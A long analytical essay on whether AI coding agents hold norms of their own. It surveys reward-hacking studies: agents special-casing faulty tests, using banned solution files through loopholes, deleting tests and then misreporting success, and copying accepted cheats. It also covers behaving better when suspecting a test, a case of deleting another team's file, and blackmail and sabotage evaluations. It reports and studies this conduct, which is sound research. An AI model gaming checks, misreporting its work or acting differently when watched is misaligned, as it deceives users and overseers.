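In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems with tests that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems turned out, like the February example, to have tests that either contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. In at least one case the expected answer was arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without special-casing or tampering.

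| Agent | Special-cased, 145 sound problems | Special-cased, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The figures in the last column represent only four, three and two problems, so the order of the agents means little. But each agent special-cased far more often when the tests were faulty.

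The sound problems are in some ways more informative, because on 21% to 37% of them, depending on the agent, the agent made a legitimate attempt, failed at least one visible test and left it failing. It could have special-cased those tests too, and an agent whose only norm was to pass the visible tests would have done so. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis that agents follow that norm, at least for these 2025 models. On 20.7% of the sound problems, however, Claude Code wrote code that handled part of the problem and relied on guesses or patterns in the tests for the rest.

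Some behavior only looks like tampering. Gemini CLI deleted the testing script several times, but its solution was correct each time. Gabor and colleagues think that it learned during training to clean up test files it had written itself, and that it applied this habit to a file that belonged to somebody else.

ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, consists of tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran it on four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which took this shortcut in 78% to 100% of the tasks. They conclude that special-casing contradictory tests is "a reflex for capable coding models". On EvilGenie, the same four models took shortcuts in at most 2% of tasks. Almost all of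 EvilGenie's problems have an honest solution that passes, and stronger models presumably find it more often.

An agent that special-cases a test is not necessarily indifferent to the user. A user who supplies a test expecting 29 days in February 2100, which is not a leap year, may have made a mistake or may need to match another program's dates, as Excel does by treating 1900 as a leap year. An agent that special-cases 2100 may therefore have misjudged which of two conflicting instructions the user would prioritize.

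The agent's report to the user helps tell these possibilities apart. If the agent says that the third test contradicts the calendar and that it followed the test, the user can reverse the decision. The user wouldn't learn of the conflict from an agent that reported only that all three tests pass. A count of special-cased solutions would not distinguish these two agents.

A similar conflict arose while Anthropic was training Claude Fable 5.2. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that the model knew a published answer was wrong but suspected that it matched the answer key and would be rewarded anyway. The model reasoned that an honest answer would score worse than the expected one, so it could distinguish whether an answer was correct from whether it would be rewarded.

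### Tests that the agent cannot see

Held-out tests can reveal that an agent has passed the visible tests without doing the task, even when the visible tests are correct. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The agents could read in the specification that users would combine features.

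Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between a program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. A program that passes all 59 visible tests and 62 of 93 held-out tests (67%) has a gap of 33 percentage points.

All the agents could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the held-out ones, and larger programs failed more. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap between visible and held-out scores grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In their detailed analysis, the increase is about 27 points and applies to the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed, not to the gap in a typical run. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Still, the largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

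Limited skill can produce a gap as well as reward hacking. Someone can write two features that work separately without realizing that they fail together. Weaker models passed as many visible tests as stronger ones but had larger gaps, which suggests that much of the gap reflects limited skill. We should therefore expect some gap even from an agent that follows the norm "do what the user wants", because it may try to build a working database and fail.

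At the other extreme, one agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests. An agent wouldn't do this by accident, but the gap does not distinguish it from an honest failure. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how far a passing report can mislead a user than of what norm produced the code.

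More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The agents received results only from the visible tests, so they could not learn about the hidden failures directly. But combined use was in the specification, so they could have written their own tests for it. After the visible tests passed, an agent guided by the user's purpose would still have had a reason to do that, unlike one guided by the visible tests.

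### What happens when the user forbids shortcuts

A ban makes the user's wishes explicit, so an agent that breaks it has less excuse than one that misjudged an ambiguous test. Roth and colleagues took 89 tasks from an established benchmark of computer work and left a copy of each task's solution and tests where the agent could find it. A note with the files explained what they were for but did not forbid using them, and software recorded whether the agent opened them. The researchers then varied one instruction in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of runs in which two of the five models used the planted files.

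| Model | No instruction | "Avoid unintended solutions" (paraphrased) | Ban on the folder by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files when the prompt banned them. This is hard to reconcile with a norm of passing the visible check, because the ban did not make the files less useful for passing. But an agent that cared about the purpose of the task should also have avoided the files under the general instruction, and GPT-5.6 Sol still used them in about one run in six. The general instruction also lowered GLM-5.2's rate only from 44.9% to 25.0%. Some of these agents may have regarded the files as an ordinary resource, as a new employee might regard a colleague's finished report in a shared folder.

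In one run without any instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, told the user and offered to redo the work without it. That run counts as a hack, although the agent left the choice to the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the solution files more often with the general warning than without it, perhaps because the warning revealed that a shortcut existed. In one run it considered whether using the solution was an exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving. When GLM-5.2 was explicitly forbidden to read the files, it noted that the instruction did not forbid running them.

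GLM-5.2's reasoning resembles that of someone looking for a loophole in a contract. The ban clearly influenced the agent, but as one more condition to satisfy, like a test. An agent can therefore obey an instruction to the letter without being influenced by its purpose.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 security exercises under three prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no ban and 8.5% with the strictest prompt. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four the instruction made cheating more common. The strictest prompt also warned that cheating would count as automatic failure, so part of the drop may come from models avoiding a penalty rather than doing what the user asked.

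Preventing answers from leaking does not always stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. On hard problems, nearly every model tried to recover the answer instead of working it out, and when simpler searches failed, models tried more specialized ones. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak answers, where the models learned to look for them.

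If an agent tries several routes to the same result, a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed reflex. Training could also have taught the whole sequence of attempts, but on Butlin's account training can produce goals. A stronger objection to the goal explanation is that the behaviour depends heavily on the problem. Gui's models made most of their attempts on the hardest problems, and the models in Roth and colleagues' study also took more shortcuts on harder tasks. In the latter study, half of the agents that used the planted files after a general warning first did so in the opening quarter of the run, before they could have exhausted the honest approaches. This suggests that agents don't resort to shortcuts only when honest work fails.

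The models' ranking also changes between benchmarks. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 used planted files most often but took the fewest shortcuts on ImpossibleBench. We would expect such a reversal if the models had habits that vary with context, but not if they shared a single norm of passing the check that some held more strongly than others.

An agent that breaks an explicit ban is not following the user's standard, nor presumably the one its developers intended, but this doesn't show that it has a standard of its own. A thermostat with a faulty sensor may hold a room at 25 degrees when the householder set it to 20, without having acquired a different standard. To attribute a different norm to the agent, we would need evidence that it treats falling short of some other standard as a failure, for example by detecting that a shortcut did not work and correcting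 it. Gui's models did roughly that when they tried one search after another.

### What happens when training permits shortcuts

Permission to cheat changes what the user wants, so it should matter a great deal to an agent that follows the user's wishes. In the first round of an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Shortcuts can spread from one agent to another, but 33% of these agents cheated before they had seen any other agent's work. The statement falls short of permission, because a user can accept work without approving of how the agent did it. Even so, about two-thirds of the agents did not cheat, although they only needed to pass the tests.

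A more revealing experiment, which researchers at Anthropic published in November 2025, used permission during training. It had four main steps.

1. The researchers gave a language model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks.
2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose tests it could cheat. In the main runs they chose problems that were hard to solve honestly, which made the model learn to cheat faster.
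3. They tested the trained model in other situations. Some tests were simple conversations, others gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, and one was a realistic coding job that it could sabotage.
4. They repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, and ran the same tests again.

Without the line, the model that had learned to cheat also behaved badly in the other situations, although the training had not rewarded sabotage or blackmail. Adding the line reduced this bad behaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated just as readily on the training tasks, in over 99% of cases.

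The verifier rewarded the same kind of answer in both versions, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. Suppose the February function earns a reward of 1 for wrongly returning 29 in 2100. That code ignores the request if the user asked for a function that follows the calendar, but obeys it if the user asked the model to match the tests even where they are wrong. Training strengthens whatever in the model produced the answer, which can be a general disregard for instructions in the first case and obedience in the second.

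"Do what training rewarded" is therefore too coarse a description of a norm, because two models given the same rewards for the same code can learn different things about when to write it. For the same reason, nobody can infer a model's norm from its special-cased code without considering what the prompt asked for.

A less interesting possible explanation for the result is that the model learned to misbehave only when the line was present, and the tests in other situations did not include it. The line would then trigger misbehavior rather than permit it. One could test this by giving the model more coding tasks without the line. If it still cheated on those but behaved well elsewhere, the trigger could not be the whole explanation. A line unrelated to cheating, such as the date, would be a useful control.

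Other evidence on how far such training spreads is mixed. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training GPT-4.1 on examples of nearly harmless shortcuts raised the rate at which it took harmful ones from 28% to 78%, so the model learned more than a habit tied to particular tasks. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes repeated attempts to use reinforcement learning to teach Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to cheat. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for ways to cheat. As with self-checking, reward can strengthen a shortcut only after the model has tried it.

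### The latest rates, and whether models suspect a test

In one independent comparison, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less often than most of their rivals. Gray Swan launched the comparison, a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from it.

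| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a check. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

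Low rates of cheating refute the idea that any model trained with verifiable rewards must put passing the check above everything else, but they do not show that these models have adopted the user's purpose as their norm. If developers penalized cheating in training, a model that follows the norm "do what training rewarded" would also work honestly. The two hypotheses predict different behavior when a model finds a shortcut that no developer thought to penalize, and a low average over 25 scenarios does not show what a model would do then.

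The result also depends on the benchmark. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from another benchmark, which is still in development. On it, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On closer inspection, Fable 5.2 had sometimes misdescribed its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code.

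That post also has evidence on whether models cheat less because they suspect a test. On a task with an obvious planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

One reading is that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes somebody is watching. It would then be like a pupil who stops copying when the teacher looks up. It would know the rule, but behave well for some other reason. Another reading is that the line gave the model information about the task. If a benchmark measures behaviour, then how the agent gets the result matters, and an agent trying to do what the user wants would take that into account. Telling the model that the user cares how it does the work, without mentioning a test,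 would help to separate these readings.

Models may also suspect a test when nobody mentions one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic took readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model behave better, artificial tests would underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

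### Agents that call a shortcut wrong and take it anyway

Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem, because the users are not testing the agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. About 5,000 came from a public collection, and the rest were Transluce's own. The judges looked for agents that misreported their success and for agents that weakened tests or reviews without permission. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences.

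| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakened monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The difference between the two collections may come from the models, the tasks or the users, so neither figure is a general rate. In one session, the agent had to convert a set of tests. It deleted one it could not get to pass, acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests. Zhang also describes agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

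Other researchers have seen the same mixture of knowledge and misconduct. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models which exploited faults in METR's scoring showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked about them. METR concluded that the models understood the users' goals but did not share them. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stated in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the five models in AISI's security tests would not admit to cheating when asked.

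These are the hardest cases to interpret, because an agent that states the user's standard has not misread it. It might know the standard but not be guided by it, as an atheist can know what a religion forbids. Or the standard might guide the agent, but a stronger tendency to produce a passing result might override it. The stated objection might also have no effect, like many of the written reasoning steps that Zhao, Sun and colleagues altered.

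If an agent lies about the result, we still can't tell which of these explanations is right. People often hide that they broke a norm because they accept it and are ashamed, but an agent guided only by approval would also hide it, because the user who reads the final report is one more check to pass.

The published examples are also a biased sample. Investigators searching for misconduct find runs in which an agent objected to a shortcut but took it anyway, and they have no reason to collect runs in which the objection stopped it. Roth and colleagues print one run of the second kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, after only a general warning, resolved to avoid leaked answers and treat the private test data as truly private. We would have to count both kinds of run to learn whether such thoughts affect what agents do.

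Suppose agents call a shortcut wrong in 100 runs and still take it in 10 of them, but take it in 40 of 100 comparable runs where they don't object. The 10 runs would then look like lapses from a norm that usually has some force. If agents took the shortcut in 40 runs of each group, the objection would seem to have no effect on what they do. The comparison could still mislead, because agents might object more often when they were already unlikely to cheat. A better experiment would insert the objection into the agent's reasoning in half the runs and remove it in the others.

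What an agent does after a breach would also be evidence of whether it holds the norm. If it later restored a disabled test without being asked, or corrected its report, the standard would have affected its behaviour even though it had not prevented the breach. Similarly, a pupil who copies an answer the night before a deadline may still hold honesty as a norm. We would look for evidence in what the pupil does the next day, and on the many other nights when copying would have been just as easy.

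## Human norms learned from others, and whether verifiers differ

A pupil who holds honesty as a norm learned it from parents and teachers, partly through praise and punishment. People acquire most of their standards this way, which suggests an objection to the argument that an agent's standards belong to its designers.

1. People learn spelling, arithmetic and the standards of their trade from others.
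2. Many of these standards become their own, so that breaking one is a failure for them even if nobody else notices.
3. An outside origin therefore does not prevent a standard from being someone's own.
4. So the fact that other people wrote an agent's tests and chose its rewards does not show that the agent only consults somebody else's standard.

This is a parity objection, because it applies the same rule to agents and people. I think it succeeds against any argument that relies on origin alone. But it only removes a reason to deny that agents have norms of their own, and gives no reason to think they do. A parking meter also gets its standard from people, and that standard never becomes the meter's own. People go through some change between learning a rule and holding it as a norm, and the objection helps the case for AI agents only if agents go through a similar change.

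### The apprentice and the inspector

Suppose an apprentice electrician is learning to wire sockets. A slightly loose screw terminal can work on the day of the inspection but overheat years later. The inspector tests every circuit but opens only some of the boxes.

| Stage | The apprentice | A coding agent's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the check | Tightens a terminal after the inspector rejects it | Edits the code after a test fails |
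| Anticipates the check | Tightens the terminals in boxes the inspector usually opens | Writes code that it expects to pass |
| Goes beyond the check | Tightens the terminals in boxes that nobody will open | Handles the year 2100, which no test covers |
| Overrules the check | Redoes a terminal that the inspector has just passed | Reports a fault in its code although every test passes |

By the last stage the standard seems to be the apprentice's own. The apprentice still relies on other people, who discovered that loose terminals overheat and put it in the training manuals, but can now use this knowledge to challenge the inspector's verdict.

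An apprentice could also work carefully in closed boxes out of habit or a fear of lawsuits. Two changes would help to distinguish these motives. If the inspector's checklist stopped mentioning terminals, an apprentice who wanted to prevent fires would still tighten them, but one who only wanted to pass would not. If a manufacturer then introduced a terminal that could not work loose, only the apprentice acting from habit would keep checking it, since checking would no longer help to prevent fires.

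An experimenter could likewise change a coding agent's tests while keeping the user's purpose fixed, then change the purpose while keeping the tests fixed. An agent guided by the purpose should respond only to the second change. This would show which standard guides the agent, but people disagree about what more it takes for a taught standard to become one's own.

### How a taught norm becomes one's own

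*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) lists several rival accounts from research on human norms. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich emphasize an intrinsic motivation to follow and enforce norms. On this account, an apprentice has made a standard their own when they follow it for its own sake and object when a colleague breaks it.

It is hard to test why a trained model complies with a norm. The model does good work in ordinary use without being rewarded, but a tendency to seek acceptance, left over from training, would also continue without reward. Whether the model enforces the norm on others may be more informative, because a model that only seeks acceptance for its own work has little reason to object to somebody else's.

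Other researchers think that people acquire norms through general learning processes, such as reinforcement and the correction of false predictions. On a related view, the human capacity for norms is a "cognitive gadget", the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's term for a mental skill that people learn from their culture. These views offer the most support for the idea that AI agents could have norms of their own, since reward training is also reinforcement and models learn from text that contains much of human culture. Still, the same kind of learning could affect a child differently, because a child has needs and attachments before anyone teaches them a rule.

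The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasizes shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal together as "we". The apprentice can criticize the inspector because both are supposed to be making the building safe. To meet this condition, an agent would have to treat the user's task as a joint project, not just an order. Writing "we should fix this test" would not show that it did, because such phrases are common in the text it learned from.

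The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that norms depend on people holding one another to account. An apprentice who says "this socket is safe" takes on a commitment. Others can ask for reasons, and if the socket burns out they can stop trusting the apprentice's word. Brandom calls keeping track of such commitments scorekeeping. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies this idea to language models and concludes that only the human in a conversation keeps score. In Fenoglio's account, people assess what the model writes, but the model takes on no commitments and bears no consequences.

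Fenoglio's criterion concerns a system's position in a practice, so no test of the system's abilities could show that it meets the criterion. Even a model that reported its own errors perfectly would fall outside the practice. The criterion is a reasonable account of who is responsible for a bad patch, but it seems less reasonable as an account of whose standard guides the work, because an apprentice who lost their licence would lose their standing in the practice but could still work to the same standards. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position in the practice.

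Bickhard has a social account of persons as well as a biological account of function. In his view, an infant becomes a person by learning to take part in practices such as conversation, which exist only because the participants' expectations fit together. Social norms are therefore part of what the person has become, not rules added to an already complete person. This explains how the apprentice's standard can be their own although it came from others and has nothing to do with survival. An agent trained on records of conversations has not taken part in them. One trained through interaction with people comes closer, but Bickhard would still ask whether the interaction forms something that maintains itself.

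### When the whole group is wrong

Spelling and arithmetic are both taught, but only in spelling does general agreement determine what is correct. If everyone began to spell "necessary" with two c's, that would become the correct spelling, but 7 × 8 would still be 56 even if everyone wrote 54.

The philosopher John Haugeland argued that agreement with a group cannot explain norms of truth, because someone who answers to the truth must be willing to let results count against what everybody accepts. They have to check surprising results rather than explain them away, and if the trouble continues they may have to give up the accepted method. Other people can teach this attitude, but it cannot consist in doing what they do.

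Some verifiers enforce conventions, and others check standards that nobody can change by choice. A style checker that requires four-space indents enforces a convention, since the project could have chosen two. A proof checker is supposed to accept only valid proofs, and the company that runs it cannot make an invalid proof valid by accepting it. A model that had only learned to agree with its verifier would treat these cases alike, but a model whose standard was truth would object if the proof checker accepted a false theorem.

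Models often give way to a group. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Anagnou and Salge discuss, adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity. They took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and asked them again in a simulated conversation where the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. In many cases the model switched to that answer. It might have been deferring to people who seemed better informed, or trying to fit in. In a later study, Bito and colleagues used questions with no correct answer and found that five of six models conformed more under social pressure, for example when the vote was public or would count in a performance review.

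Asch found that people conform too, so occasional conformity does not show that someone lacks a norm of truth. Whether anything limits the conformity matters more.

### What agents do when a colleague's shortcut is accepted

Vaid tested how far a teammate's example could override an explicit rule in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and main outcome before each experiment. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions banned special-casing and changes to the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. The record usually included labels from the software, which normally marked a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

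An agent facing the faulty test for February 2100 might therefore see that a teammate had added a special case that returns 29 for 2100, and that the system had accepted the code.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
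| An empty record on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 32% |
| A neighbour's cheat, in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No neighbour's cheat, in such a network | 2% |

All these figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid posted the paper on 24 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) dates it to 4 August, but the paper cites work from October.

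Like an apprentice who follows the rules until a colleague gets away with breaking them, Luna usually cheated once the system had accepted one cheat, even though the ban was still in place. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating if it came before the system accepted the cheat, but had little effect afterwards. Most agents copied a cheat even when the software had labelled it "rejected".

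This is strong evidence that Luna's honesty depended on what others did and what the system accepted, but weaker evidence that Luna is fundamentally different from people. Vaid cites field experiments by Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in which people were more likely to litter where others had already broken a rule. An accepted cheat also gives an agent information about the user, from which it could reasonably infer that nobody meant the ban seriously, as a new employee might after seeing a manager approve something the handbook forbids.

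In one experiment, copying fell when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Because the line covered both the reversal and the penalty, the result doesn't show whether the agents were responding to the threat of punishment or had learned that cheating was less likely to pass.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It may have resembled the apprentice who has made the standard their own, or it may have been more obedient, since the instructions banned cheating and asked agents to report an impossible task. Repeating the experiment without those instructions would show whether it still objected to the faulty test. Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, so the result cannot show which differences in training mattered.

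A small replication with other Claude models found no copying. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, built a small program that adds sales tax and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Two tests implied a tax rate of 15%, but a third wrongly expected 116 instead of 115 for a price of 100. In some versions, the program already contained a special case for a different price, with a comment saying a reviewer had approved it. None of the 200 runs added a special case to pass the faulty test.

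The old special case also survived in all 80 runs that had it in their code. Mawer considers this the more worrying result. It could mean that the agents applied the standard to their own work but not to others'. But a careful programmer who has to fix one test may also leave unrelated code alone, especially if a reviewer has approved it. Mawer scored only the final files, so an agent that left the special case in place but warned the user about it would have counted as doing nothing.

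Some agents try to enforce standards. The news site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a group of agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared what they found. After the group had solved 37 problems legitimately, one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The exploit spread, and the group used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents resisted. They checked the fake proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter verification, but had no way to stop the exploit.

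The agents objected to work that the grader had accepted, which on Sripada and Stich's account is the behaviour in these experiments most suggestive of norms. They may have been imitating human whistleblowers, but people also learn to object from the example of others. We would learn more by testing whether the agents keep objecting when they lose something by it, such as credit for their own proofs.

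### Teaching reasons as well as cases

An electrical inspector can tell an apprentice why a loose terminal is dangerous, but a verifier's reward is usually a single number. If reasons help people apply a standard in situations their teachers didn't foresee, they might help models do the same.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this on moral standards. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples, then measured how often each version misbehaved in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

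| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| An AI resists similar temptations and reasons about its values | About 3% |
| An AI gives users careful advice about the users' own dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final revision | 19% |

The model trained only on resisting temptation improved only a little, despite about 10,000 examples in situations much like the test. Training on advice to users worked far better, although in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action itself. The advice-trained model also did better than models trained on situations like the test in a separate, broader assessment of behaviour.

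Explanations can help because an example alone doesn't show why the behaviour was right. An AI that refuses to blackmail an engineer might be avoiding harm, obeying the company or avoiding anything that mentions an affair. Giving the reason narrows the possibilities, just as telling an apprentice about overheating explains why an unopened box matters.

But the last row of the table shows that advice about moral dilemmas was not enough by itself. In the final revision, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, even though the examples still contained the advice. So the quality of the answers or their fit with the constitution must have mattered. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to fully understand why their methods work.

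The researchers also tested whether a model that learned the constitution from documents had merely memorized it. Models that recalled it better tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less, which suggests that they learned more than how to recite it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. In one of the tests, the AI also misbehaved more when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude.

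These two findings suggest that a model can learn what Claude values without fully treating those values as its own. An apprentice can likewise describe what a good electrician would do before caring about doing it. If the apprentice worked safely only when addressed as "electrician", we would say that they had learned a role but not yet adopted its standards. People also behave differently in different roles, but a standard is weakly held if a change of name is enough to make someone drop it.

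Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who leads Anthropic's research into what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that much training generalized poorly, but it suggests that their most successful methods have not solved the general problem.

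Kutasov and colleagues' results also concern moral dilemmas, not tests and answer keys. They explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. A verifier can undo a lesson, just as an apprentice who has heard good reasons for tightening terminals may still stop doing it if every inspector rewards speed.

### Norms among machines

Anagnou and Salge propose looking for norms without first deciding what kind of mind norms require. They study norms in groups, and their definition leads to three tests.

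1. Do the members of the group come to behave more alike?
2. Does the shared behaviour depend on how members react to one another? To find out, the experimenter removes their means of rewarding or punishing each other and observes whether the behaviour disappears. Behaviour that persists can still count if the same community maintained it earlier.
3. Could the group have settled on something else? The experimenter runs it many times from similar starting conditions and observes whether the outcome varies.

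Animals in a dry landscape may all drink from the same place because it has the only water, not because they are following a norm. Similarly, coding agents trained separately with the same verifier may all learn to get leap years right, but none of them reacts to whether the others do.

The test of alternatives works better for spelling than for arithmetic. Different groups can settle on "colour" or "color", but competent groups should all settle on 56 for 7 × 8. So if a standard fails the test, that shows only that the group did not create the standard by settling on it, and an individual may still have a norm of truth.

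In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, 24 language-model agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten names for an object. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The group settled on one name, which varied between runs, so Anagnou and Salge count the shared name as a norm. But the experimenters had told the agents to maximize their points. The result shows that models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a stake in it, but not what stakes they have without being given any.

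Vaid's agents pass the test of similarity, but it is unclear whether they pass the others. They influenced one another through the record, but the software decided what to accept and the agents could not punish a cheat. Vaid also planted cheats in many of the records, so those experiments do not show that similar groups, left to themselves, would settle on honesty in one run and cheating in another.

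Anagnou and Salge define a system as having a stake in something if it behaves differently when that thing is threatened. They deny that language models have needs or any stake in their own continuation, but argue that the models can acquire emulated stakes through training. For example, a model trained on text by people who cared about acceptance may act as if acceptance matters to it.

They agree that training on human ratings is a kind of social maintenance, because people reward the answers they prefer. But they see a difference from training a dog with treats, which relies on a desire for food that the dog already has. A developer who designs a reward gives the model the only stake it has during that training. After training, the reward is gone, but the model continues to act as if it still had that stake.

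A verifier seems even further from the ordinary way people maintain norms, since a program rather than a person reacts to the answer. I doubt that this matters much by itself. Pupils can learn arithmetic from a program that marks their sums, and the standard they learn is as much their own as if a teacher had marked them.

### Whether an agent would have to be a person

If only persons can own norms, it is much harder to say whether AI agents have norms of their own. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle be a person even if it had no feelings. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's account, on which a person needs the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, which is roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither capacity requires the ability to feel pleasure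 or pain.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current agents have these capacities, or that they will appear spontaneously as models improve. They expect developers would have to create them deliberately, through design and training choices. This supports the parity objection in one respect, because if a deliberately designed system could have its own conception of the good, then having a designer does not disqualify it.

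They also hold that the capacities must persist, because Rawls attributes them to someone who exercises them "over a complete life". A model that runs for several minutes could perhaps have feelings, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

Having a standard of one's own probably requires less than being a person. A six-year-old can care about spelling a word correctly long before having a settled view of justice or of what makes life worthwhile. So even if present agents are not persons, some of their standards could be their own. The example also counts against treating one careful run as proof that an agent has such a standard, because the child's concern lasts longer than a single spelling test.

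### Which differences remain

People also get norms from others, and they also learn by reward and by copying colleagues, so none of these distinguishes AI agents from people. Vaid's results vary so much between models that Luna's weakness cannot be generalized to all AI agents. Many verifiers fail to give reasons, but developers can add reasons to training, as Anthropic did.

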